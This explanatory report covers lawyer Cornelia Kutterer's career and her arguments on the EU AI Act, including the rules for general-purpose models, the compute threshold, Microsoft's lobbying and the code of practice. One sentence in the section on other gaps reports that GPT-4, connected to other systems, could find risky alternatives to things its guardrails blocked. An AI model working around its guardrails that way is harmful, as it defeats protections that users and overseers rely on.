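# Cornelia Kutterer on the EU AI Act and the Governance of General-Purpose AI

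## Who is Cornelia Kutterer, and what did she argue at Microsoft?

Cornelia Kutterer is a German lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union. Much of her recent writing is about the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that companies can build into many different products. She ran the legal department of BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, then worked on EU policy at Microsoft for about 15 years, and in 2023 became a researcher at MIAI, the AI institute of the University of Grenoble. This range of experience makes her views valuable, but readers need to check who she was working for when she made each statement.

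### Career and current roles

The dates below come mainly from UC Law SF's *Cornelia Kutterer* (2024), her CV on the website of the San Francisco law school where she teaches. She qualified in 1997 and in December of that year became an adviser to Barbara Weiler, a German member of the European Parliament. In 1999 she became in-house counsel at a social fund of the German building industry. From October 2000 to May 2004 she worked in the Brussels office of the American law firm Cleary Gottlieb, where she briefed clients on European regulation and did research for antitrust cases. She then worked at BEUC from June 2004 to August 2008.

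She joined Microsoft in the autumn of 2008 and left in August 2023. For her last six years there, she headed a ten-person team on responsible technology and competition and was the company's lead on AI and privacy policy in Europe. She also sat on the privacy subgroup of AETHER, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics. She began her research post at MIAI in June 2023, so the two jobs overlapped briefly.

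Since then she has held several posts at once, some of them commercial. In December 2023 she became managing director of the Belgian arm of Considerati, a legal and public affairs consultancy. Best in Brussels' *Considerati* (2026), an entry in a directory of lobbying firms, lists "pioneering technology firms" among the firm's clients, along with life sciences companies, non-profits and government bodies. In a Considerati staff announcement, Kutterer said its legal services include "AI Gap analysis and interim AI Officer roles" for clients who must comply with new rules. She no longer runs the Belgian office. The directory now names Bart Pegge as managing director, and her own entry, *Best consultants*, lists her as senior adviser, although the text she supplied still gives her old title.

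Her main job now appears to be chief legal officer of Scrydon, a startup she co-founded. This comes from Lexxion's *Cornelia Kutterer, LL.M*, an undated speaker biography that is probably the newest available. Scrydon's *We make your organisation's processes Agentic* advertises software that automates a company's work with AI agents and keeps the data under European control. She therefore has her own business interest in how the EU treats companies that build on AI.

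Lexxion also lists her part-time posts: the teaching in San Francisco, the fellowship at MIAI, a policy fellowship at SaferAI (a non-profit that researches AI safety), a seat on the board of the AI governance centre at the IAPP (the professional association for privacy specialists), and membership of the OECD's network of AI experts. The board seat may end soon, since IAPP's *Cornelia Kutterer, AIGP* gives the term as 2023 to 2026. OECD's *Cornelia Kutterer* lists her under "Business" in the expert group on AI risk, although the affiliation beside her name is Grenoble. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still lists her as a senior fellow on its *Cornelia Kutterer* page, but this role is doubtful because the text seems to date from 2023 and Lexxion omits the post.

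### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is modelled on EU product-safety law and classifies AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, if they meet certain conditions. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and deepfakes, so that people know what they are dealing with. Most AI falls outside these categories and faces few new duties.

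The AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. A system's risk level depends largely on its "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and documentation.

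This scheme did not originally cover general-purpose models. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for them because ChatGPT and similar models arrived halfway through the legislative process. Providers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. There are extra duties on systemic risk for the most capable models, which the law identifies partly by the computing power used in training. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

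The main parts apply in stages:

- February 2025: the first eight bans.
- August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026.
- December 2026: a ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Lawmakers added it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act.
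- December 2027: the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. AI built into products that already fall under safety law follows in August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and the Omnibus put them back.

### What she said in May 2021

Kutterer represented Microsoft on two public panels within six weeks of the Commission's proposal. The first, on 5 May 2021, was at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller (2021), in *Event Recap*, reports that she welcomed the focus on high-risk uses and the clear breakdown of responsibilities between developers and deployers, but objected to the technical requirements. The draft called for training data that were "error-free" and "complete", and she questioned whether any dataset could meet that standard and whether clean data would produce unbiased results. (Accurate records of a firm's past hiring can still teach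 a system to prefer men.) She also pointed out that developers often have to trade accuracy against fairness, so a law that requires both may be impossible to comply with.

The final Act came close to her position on data. Article 10 requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". It is impossible to tell whether her remarks contributed to this wording.

The second panel was on 31 May at POLITICO's AI Summit. The fullest account of it is Microsoft's own, *Will the EU’s planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?* (2021). Lucilla Sioli of the Commission began by explaining that the proposal regulated uses of AI, not the technology itself. Kutterer agreed that the law should restrict risky uses rather than the technology's development, and said the Commission had done "a great job" in working out what was high-risk and what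 to ban.

Kutterer said that Microsoft had been calling for regulation of facial recognition since 2018 and generally supported the Commission's approach. The draft banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. She left those exceptions to the legislators but thought extra transparency duties for the police would improve the proposal.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, was much less content and called the exceptions "far too broad". Because the draft left the authorities free to buy the technology and install the cameras, he said it was "just regulating when the switch can be turned on and off". He also read out the draft's definition of biometric categorisation, which listed hair colour alongside political orientation, and called it crazy because a machine can read hair colour from a face but not political orientation. Microsoft's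 account records no direct exchange between Leufer and Kutterer on these points. Her remedy would hardly have satisfied him, though, because it required police to report how they used a camera network, while he objected to letting them build one.

Her most interesting remark was about intended purpose. Under the draft, she said, the provider would have to define the intended use, "but there are gazillions of potential uses", particularly for what she called foundational AI systems. Someone who sells a CV screener knows what it is for and can test it for that, but someone who sells a system that can summarise, translate, classify and answer questions must either try to list every use or leave most of them out, and the system's legal category depends on which uses are listed. She made this point eighteen months before ChatGPT came out. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could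 define companies' EU regulatory burden*, still found that the concept "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems.

This also led her to complain that providers would fill in forms about a system's purposes, but citizens would have no comprehensive way of seeing when anyone actually used it on them. She thought knowing about actual use would probably help citizens most. The final Act partly addresses this. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, but private companies that only deploy them need not, and the police entries are in a section closed to the public.

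When asked about innovation, Kutterer said that certifying compliance could become a hurdle for small and medium-sized firms. Microsoft also used this argument in private. Its July 2021 discussion with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department in charge of the draft, touched on the possible impact on start-ups and small firms, according to minutes cited in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report by Camille Schyns (2023) for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

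### Microsoft's position, 2020 to 2023

If a general tool has no single purpose, someone other than its maker has to answer for what people do with it. As early as 2020, in reply to the Commission's first plans, Microsoft asked for duties to fall on "those best placed to comply with them". It specified who that was in a blog post, *A Balancing Act*, in the autumn of 2021, about six months after the Commission's proposal. The post names no author, so this report treats it as the company's view.

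The post gives the example of a restaurant that buys a text-analysis service. Using it to find favourable customer reviews is low-risk, but using the same service, unchanged, to scan CVs for keywords and shortlist job applicants puts people's fundamental rights at stake. Microsoft added that suppliers often cannot see how customers build such services into their own systems. It concluded that accountability should lie with those "closest to the potentially impacted citizens", especially for the high-risk services on the Act's list, and that they should also monitor systems after sale. It asked for a separate role of "deployer" in the Act's text. Suppliers would remain responsible for developing their systems properly, with testing, transparency and internal governance.

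This is a little less positive than what Kutterer had said in May, when, by Mueller's account, she found the division of roles clear. By the autumn, the company thought the product-safety model made it hard to allocate the duties.

The restaurant example shows convincingly that risk depends on use, but it is weaker evidence that the user can deal with the risk. The restaurant knows that it is screening applicants, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it probably has nobody who could test for bias. Microsoft can run such tests without knowing which restaurant is using the model. The argument was always about how much of the supplier's share should be a legal duty.

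In the autumn of 2022, member states were discussing whether to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. According to Schyns, Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency of the Council, the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws, that it saw "no need" for a specific section on the subject. It argued that a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing the purpose of a general tool. Kutterer had made the same point in May 2021, and Microsoft was now using it to argue for leaving such tools out. In March 2023 Microsoft was still asking the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes obtained by the same campaign group and published in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

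Microsoft's position had changed three months later, in June 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, set out five proposals in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*. Four were broad: build on existing safety frameworks, require emergency brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure, make AI more transparent and open to academics, and form public-private partnerships. The other was a legal framework that follows the layers of the technology, with obligations for applications, for the data centres underneath, and for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models". Smith also wanted a voluntary international code to include licensing for those models. He kept the company's earlier principle in altered form, so that duties would now go to those closest to decisions on "design, deployment, and use", including developers, who make the design decisions.

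Corporate Europe Observatory reports, from papers sent to governments, that Microsoft welcomed the European Parliament's targeted approach to foundation models during the final negotiations, around September 2023, but wanted to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that a company does not place on the market. Microsoft also called the disclosure of copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome". Kutterer had left the company by then. Its earlier positions fell within her field while she worked there, but they were the company's, and there is no record of how far she shaped or shared each one.

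### What this would have meant for Microsoft

Microsoft was selling general AI services to very many customers and was the largest investor in OpenAI. Under the position it took in 2021 and 2022, it would have had all the high-risk duties only when Microsoft itself sold a system for a use listed as high-risk. In the restaurant example, Microsoft would have tested and documented the text service once for all customers, and the restaurant would have been responsible for the hiring.

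Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that this left "Big Tech off the hook". That is harsh but not far wrong about the position up to March 2023, and it exposes a weakness in the appeal to small firms' interests. Schyns argues that keeping general-purpose AI out of the Act would have left Europe's small companies with the heavy compliance work. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told her that his association had advised members not to sign an industry letter calling for that exclusion, because it saw no benefit for them. Microsoft could fairly reply that treating every general tool as high-risk would raise costs for all the customers who only want to sort reviews. But the critics' verdict fits the June 2023 proposals less well, because those would have put new duties on Microsoft and its closest partner.

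The final Act gave the company much of what it had asked for. Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the law, gives the example of the software firm SAP. If SAP takes a general-purpose model and gives it an intended purpose such as recruitment, SAP becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the obligations. The model's maker has to supply documentation and help SAP comply. The restaurant would be in much the same position. Under Article 25, a business that adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The original supplier must cooperate with that business unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. Bertuzzi observed in January 2025 that some suppliers were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their exposure. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI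 Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that Microsoft wanted the EU to clarify what developers must do to stop customers from breaking the new rules.

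## Did she think the rules for general-purpose models fit a risk-based law?

Kutterer thought the rules for general-purpose models fit a risk-based law, although she found a good deal wrong with the details. Her fullest treatment of the question, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), came five months after she left Microsoft and examined the political deal that EU lawmakers had reached on 8 December 2023. There was no official text yet, so she worked from a leaked compromise proposal and called her article a "beta version".

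### Two tiers of duties

The deal put general-purpose models in two tiers. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

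Nearly all of this survived. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the duties for all providers, contains the same four, and the extra duties are in Article 55. But the final Act differs from her description in a few places:

- In the draft, a systemic risk had to affect the EU market through the model's reach and also threaten health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The final definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough.
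- She wrote that the Commission had the authority to change the thresholds. The final Act obliges it to do so "when necessary".
- Under the draft, the provider of a systemic-risk model that did not follow an approved code needed the Commission's approval for its alternative. The final Act has the Commission assess the alternative, and applies this to all providers of general-purpose models.

### Why she thought the law was still risk-based

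The 2021 proposal regulated finished systems according to their use, and a company that supplied a model for someone else's system only had to cooperate. In the Council, Slovenia's presidency then excluded general-purpose AI, France's extended some of the high-risk duties to it, and the Czech presidency kept that idea but left the details for later. The duties in the French and Czech versions still depended on high-risk uses, so a developer could escape them by forbidding such uses in its terms.

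Kutterer argued that systemic risks differ from other risks because they are not tied to any one use, so a law that covers only specific uses will miss them. She concluded that adding a category for them widened the Act's scope but "does not depart from the risk-based approach". She saw the documentation duties as continuing the cooperation called for in the 2021 draft. She wrote that these duties bind a small number of companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models.

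This is a good argument for the upper tier, where the duties increase with the supposed danger. It is weaker for the lower tier because, by her own account, those duties apply whatever risk a model poses. The better defence of the lower-tier duties is practical, since a firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's model cannot meet its own obligations if it knows nothing about how the model was made.

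She compared the two tiers with those of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. All platforms have basic duties under the DSA, and the very large ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The structures match, but the triggers for the top tier are different. A platform enters the DSA's top tier once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, which gives some idea of how many people it could harm. The AI Act's main trigger is the computing power used to train a model, and a model can meet it before it has any customers.

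The right to contest a classification resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" platforms. A company that objects to its designation under the Digital Services Act has to go to court, as Zalando and Amazon did. Under the Digital Markets Act, it can object directly to the Commission, which was then investigating such arguments from Apple and Microsoft, Kutterer's former employer. She suggested that lawmakers gave model providers a similar right because so little was known about the risks specific to these models.

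The final version of this right is narrow. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can submit arguments against the classification with that notification, but they can succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines adds that if the arguments fail, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

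Some scholars wanted to regulate foundation models under the DSA. Kutterer understood why, because a developer's guardrails work much like a platform's content moderation. But the DSA covers services that pass on other people's material, whereas developers choose their training data. She was also uneasy about the overlap between the DSA and the AI Act. When a very large platform builds a model into its service, a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) presumes that the model meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless the model shows significant risks that the DSA does not cover. She objected that this assumes the platform developed the model itself. The final Act kept the presumption, in recital 118.

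### Ebers's objection

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, takes the opposite view in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote the paper with support from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, and states that the views are his own.

Ebers begins with the Act's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. He argues that this cannot be estimated for a model that could go into almost any product, so the Act refers only in general terms to health, safety, rights and "society as a whole". Providers cannot tell from this what counts as a systemic risk or how to reduce it. He also thinks a truly risk-based law would regulate applications rather than the technology, and would weigh the benefits of AI against the harms.

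Kutterer and Ebers are to some extent answering different questions. Kutterer asked whether the model rules broke with the rest of the AI Act, while Ebers measures the whole Act against an ideal. He thinks the older parts also fall short, and considers the list of high-risk uses a political compromise with little evidence behind it. If he is right about the list, the model rules hardly depart from the rest of the Act.

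His criticism of the vagueness is stronger, and Kutterer largely agreed with it. She wrote that there was no common method for defining systemic risk. The closest she found was in a study of Russian disinformation for the Commission, in which the more dangerous a piece of content was, the smaller the audience it needed to become a systemic risk. She thought the Commission might approach models in a similar way, but it could not copy the method exactly because a model's output is not automatically public.

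Ebers does not want to scrap the rules either. He thinks the Commission can repair them by revising the threshold and working out a method for systemic risk with developers, national authorities and civil society.

### The compute threshold

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Kutterer reported that negotiators had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26.

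She gave a rough method for estimating the total: multiply the capacity of the computers by the number of seconds they spent on training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the sum is:

10,000 × (4×10^14) × (7.8×10^6) ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold. With 2,000 of the same chips, the total would be about 6.2×10^24, which is below it. The company would then have only the basic duties, unless the Commission decided otherwise.

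One of her footnotes confusingly defines FLOPs as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. The Act and her method both use the total number of operations instead.

Kutterer expected the threshold to "decay over time". Research had shown that developers were making models larger without adding enough training data. Smaller models trained on more and better data could already beat larger ones while using less computing power. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, matching the 10,000-chip model will take about 1.6×10^25 FLOP after one year and 7.8×10^24 after two. A company could then train an equally capable model without triggering the presumption.

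Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The European Commission says in one of its published answers on the Act that it should "single out the most advanced models". By that standard, an ability from two years ago may no longer count, and the threshold should probably rise as training runs grow. But if the purpose is to catch dangerous abilities, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. Kutterer touched on this problem, which the Act does not settle, when she asked whether "high-impact" capabilities were the same as the "sufficiently dangerous" ones described in a 2023 paper that had suggested a threshold of 10^26.

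Ebers criticises the threshold, arguing that risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and the context of its use. Citing Kutterer, he adds that models below the threshold can be just as risky. He also attributes the figure to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

Compute still has the advantage that developers know it early. According to Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, companies plan training well ahead and allocate the computing power at the start. A developer can therefore tell whether a model will cross the threshold before the model exists, but can test its abilities only afterwards. This makes compute useful for deciding which models to examine first, even if it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

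### What has happened to the threshold since

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 and adds no benchmark. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls this an "initial threshold" and describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do. It also says the Commission should adjust the figure over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

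The Commission's July 2025 guidelines expanded the role of compute. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though they allow exceptions in both directions. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the hypothetical 10,000-chip model, that means more than 10^25 FLOP, so hardly anyone who adapts it would qualify.

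The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can consider the number of users and the training data, among other factors. In a later set of answers, the Commission said that a model's autonomy and use of tools could be decisive, which is relevant to AI agents. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A year after the duties began to apply, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel's 60 members had "recently held" their first meeting.

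Research since 2024 has mostly supported Kutterer's doubts. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) estimated that about 25 models had exceeded the training-compute threshold, and argued that the threshold is a poor indicator of systemic risk because it is based on the performance of past models. Developers can also improve a model's results by having it do more computation when it answers a question, which the training total does not include. Carey also objects that the Act sorts models into only two groups, with or without systemic risk, and so abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk.

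Carey's example of a smaller model that poses a systemic risk because it is built into critical infrastructure is less persuasive. The Commission could designate such a model, and the Act already lists many uses in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The Commission's research centre has also been looking beyond compute. In 2025 it published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues on a criterion closer to the DSA's.

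### Other gaps she found

Kutterer complained that the definitions are circular. A systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are whatever the most advanced models have. A provider who reads both still does not know which capabilities or risks to look for. She expected this to encourage providers to contest their classification. Carey makes much the same criticism of the final text.

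She also had difficulty with the word "specific". OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 listed false statements, bias, disinformation, help with weapons and other risks, but most of them had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk she picked out was that GPT-4, when connected to other systems, could find risky alternatives to things its guardrails blocked. If only new risks count, the Act would ignore an old risk that later became systemic. The Commission seems to read the rule more broadly, since its August 2026 list of systemic risks includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, neither of which began with the largest models. But this broader reading helps only with models already in the upper tier, and a smaller model with the same problem stays outside that tier unless the Commission designates it.

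Kutterer also asked why the new duties left out narrow models, which do one kind of task. These models can also have biased training data, yet a company that builds a high-risk system on one has to get the information it needs by contract. Some may also be dangerous. She cited a Google DeepMind scheme that rates AI separately for performance and generality, which implies that a system can be extremely capable at one thing. A model that only designs proteins might be an example. The final Act did not extend the duties to narrow models.

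Benchmarks were supposed to make up for the weaknesses of compute, but she doubted that they were ready. Her main example was HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on seven measures, from accuracy to toxicity. It showed that testing is expensive and that testers struggle to get access to models. The right answer to a question also often depends on context. She warned that competition between developers on benchmarks might affect results in ways nobody had studied much.

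She therefore wanted qualified outside researchers to have access to closed models, and found that rules for this were "noticeably lacking". Such rules are still mostly missing. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office has been able to obtain access to models for evaluation since August 2026, but that power belongs to the regulator, not to outside researchers. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

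Her last objection was that the deal had missed the chance to address different degrees of openness. Developers can keep a model private, offer it through an online interface, release it in stages or publish everything. The final Act did not address these degrees either. It exempts a provider from the documentation duties if the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines add that the provider must not charge for the model. A company that publishes the weights but restricts what people may do with them gets no exemption. Models above the systemic-risk threshold carry the same duties even if they are completely open.

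### How this compares with Microsoft's position in 2021

In 2021 Microsoft argued that accountability should lie with the organisations closest to the people affected. Kutterer repeated part of this reasoning in her 2024 paper, noting that decisions made in deployment can change how a system performs and affect people's rights. But she now supported legal duties for the developers of general-purpose models, whether or not anyone used those models for high-risk purposes. This position is much closer to Microsoft's June 2023 proposals, although her paper does not take up their idea of licensing.

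## Why did she prefer a code of practice, and what role did she give industry?

The AI Act states the duties of model developers in only a few lines, so someone has to work out what assessing and reducing systemic risks means in practice. Kutterer wanted the companies to help write that detail, with researchers and civil society, in a code of practice. The Commission would approve the code and the law would back it, an arrangement called co-regulation. She preferred a code to a formal technical standard because she thought it could change faster, involve more people and suit each company better.

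### From voluntary promises to co-regulation

Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, trace the idea through a decade of EU codes. They say European policymakers long distrusted self-regulation, which was more of a British tradition. A directive on unfair commercial practices helped change this. Under it, a company can be guilty of misleading consumers if it claims to follow a code and then breaks one of the code's firm commitments.

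Their first milestone is the 2016 code on illegal hate speech, which brought the major platforms together on content moderation. Microsoft, where Kutterer was working on EU policy, was one of its four original signatories. A 2018 code on disinformation drew criticism for lacking an enforcement mechanism, and a stronger version followed in 2022. The DSA then made codes a formal way for very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, with a regulator who can act if they do not. Kutterer expected many of the older codes to move under the DSA, and in early 2025 the Commission moved the hate speech and disinformation codes there.

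In her 2024 paper, Kutterer gave a less flattering reason for the popularity of codes: the Commission often used them when member states did not want common EU rules. The disinformation code also shows how little a purely voluntary code can do. Twitter left it in May 2023, three months before the DSA's duties for large platforms began to apply. This history is a good argument for putting a law behind a code, as Kutterer wanted, but it suggests that much of the code's effect comes from the law.

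### Why not a standard?

The AI Act also allows for harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Kutterer accepted that standards offer clarity and consistency, but she objected that reaching consensus on them takes too long for a technology that changes this fast, and that they could impose one solution on very different models.

Events have supported her on speed. The Commission requested standards for AI in May 2023. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The code of practice took eight months from first draft to final text, according to the dates in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), although it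 missed its legal deadline by ten weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates the code's advantage, because the standards have to cover ten areas, from data quality to cybersecurity, for every kind of high-risk system.

Her second objection was that few outsiders take part in writing standards. Experts have to apply through their national standards bodies, which are private. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the EU's ombudsman, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). On 25 November 2026, the ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the finished standards properly and is trying to involve more civil society groups, but urged it to press the standards bodies for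 more transparency.

Addressing one of these objections can make the other worse. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, standards can take a long time because many different groups have to agree. One emergency measure in 2025 gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts, which saves time by narrowing participation. The code's solution was to combine wide consultation with a small drafting group. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, 13 independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders.

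Kutterer's third reason was that a code could combine joint commitments with individual performance indicators for each signatory. She thought this would suit risk reduction, where the right measure depends on the model and its context, but that standards might be better for benchmarking capabilities. The final code is similar, though it lacks individual targets of the kind she described. Each company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under one commitment, every provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, but each describes its own arrangements.

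She also conceded that signatories report on themselves and need to agree on common reporting methods, both of which could slow the code down. Its success would depend on the providers' readiness "to actively cooperate". She thought better risk management and a wider range of contributors would make up for these weaknesses, but she gave no evidence for this.

Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, instead emphasizes enforcement and says that success will depend on the political will and capacity to carry it out. The AI Office has at least begun to check what companies tell it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

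### Could a standard replace the code?

Under the Act, providers can rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Kutterer found it unclear why lawmakers wanted both, or why one should replace the other. Companies and civil society groups would put a great deal of work into a code that might not last. In 2025 she and Karathanasis called this provision a "Damocles sword" hanging over the code. (Their paper cites it as Article 52.4, but it is Article 53(4).)

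A standard would also give companies a presumption of conformity, which the code does not. The authorities would have to prove that a company following an approved standard had broken the law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes signatories of an approved code as having this presumption too, but the European Commission says in its published answers on standards that it is "unique to harmonised standards".

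There is no sign yet that a standard will replace the code. Article 40 allows standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's 2023 request did not include any, and in May 2026 its list of requested standards still covered only high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back standards for these models while it tests the code. This gives the code the trial Kutterer wanted, but companies that build their procedures around it cannot know how long those procedures will be enough.

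### Three codes instead of one

The joint paper came out on 7 March 2025, when the second draft of the code was under discussion and the third was late. Its first proposal was to split the code into three, covering intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation. The AI Office had already divided the drafting among four working groups, but for a single document.

Kutterer and Karathanasis claim four advantages for separate codes. People could negotiate only the subjects they knew and cared about. The less controversial codes could be finished first, without waiting for an agreement on risk. Each code could be revised separately when the technology changed. Companies could demonstrate compliance through different combinations of codes, depending on their duties.

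They support the last point with Article 56(7), which lets providers of models without systemic risk limit themselves to the basic duties. The case for a separate copyright code is clear, because copyright needs rules on licensing and on disputes with rights holders, which have little to do with, say, testing whether a model could help someone make weapons. Transparency is harder to separate from copyright, because rights holders want to know what is in the training data so they can enforce their copyright, and the paper lists them among the parties to the transparency dispute.

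Finishing the easy parts first also has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The rules on systemic risk would probably come last, although they cover the models that worry people most. Companies that already had the codes they wanted would have less reason to compromise on the remaining one.

### Promising more than the law requires

The second proposal was to treat the code as a "living framework" that would translate legal duties into technical detail, collect good practice as it developed, and let companies promise more than the legal minimum. Kutterer and Karathanasis point out that many leading developers already did more than they thought the law required, including voluntary outside audits.

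The difficulty is that a company may not promise anything extra if a regulator can punish it for falling short. Suppose a developer is legally obliged to test a model before release and volunteers to have outsiders test it again every three months. It then misses one of the extra tests. The paper suggests three ways to protect such a company:

- A firewall would separate voluntary commitments from legal duties. The AI Office could not take enforcement action over the missed test as long as the developer had met its legal obligations.
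- A safe harbour would protect a company that had tried in good faith to keep its commitments. The developer would have to show that it had made a real effort to arrange the test.
- Tiers would mark each part of the code as either a core requirement or an aspiration. Everyone would know in advance that the quarterly tests were in the second group.

The firewall and the tiers only work if people agree on where the legal minimum ends. The safe harbour avoids some of that disagreement but makes the regulator judge a company's intentions, mostly from what the company tells it. All three would also reduce the consequences of breaking a promise, and weak consequences were the complaint about the 2018 disinformation code. Kutterer and Karathanasis note that consumer law could still help enforce the code through the directive on unfair commercial practices.

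They took a similar position on audits. Companies tended to prefer assessing themselves, while regulators and civil society groups wanted mandatory third-party audits. The paper proposed independent audits for "high-risk models" and self-assessment under regulatory oversight for the others. "High-risk" here seems to mean the more dangerous general-purpose models, not the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the authors do not say where the threshold should be or who should set it.

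### The critics on both sides

Industry wanted to help write the code and wanted it to stay within the Act. Padova and Thess (2024), in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the trade association CCIA, called for broad participation by model providers because the Act relies on the code to specify its obligations. This reliance also worried some lawyers, because the code's drafters can add duties that no parliament has voted for. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), a post on Verfassungsblog, a German blog about constitutional law, warned in April that the coming code threatened to undermine the Act.

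Civil society groups thought the drafts required too little. CAIDP, an American group that campaigns on AI and human rights, wanted independent oversight and risk assessments before the release of every general-purpose model, including those below the systemic-risk threshold. The tiered audits in the joint paper would not have met that demand.

Kutterer and Karathanasis called the choice between the two camps a "false dichotomy", because a code can contain both legal requirements and voluntary extras. This helps with measures that clearly go beyond the Act, but they admit it does not settle whether outside assessment is one of them. Both camps can find support in the Act's text. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it, and recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", to be used "as appropriate".

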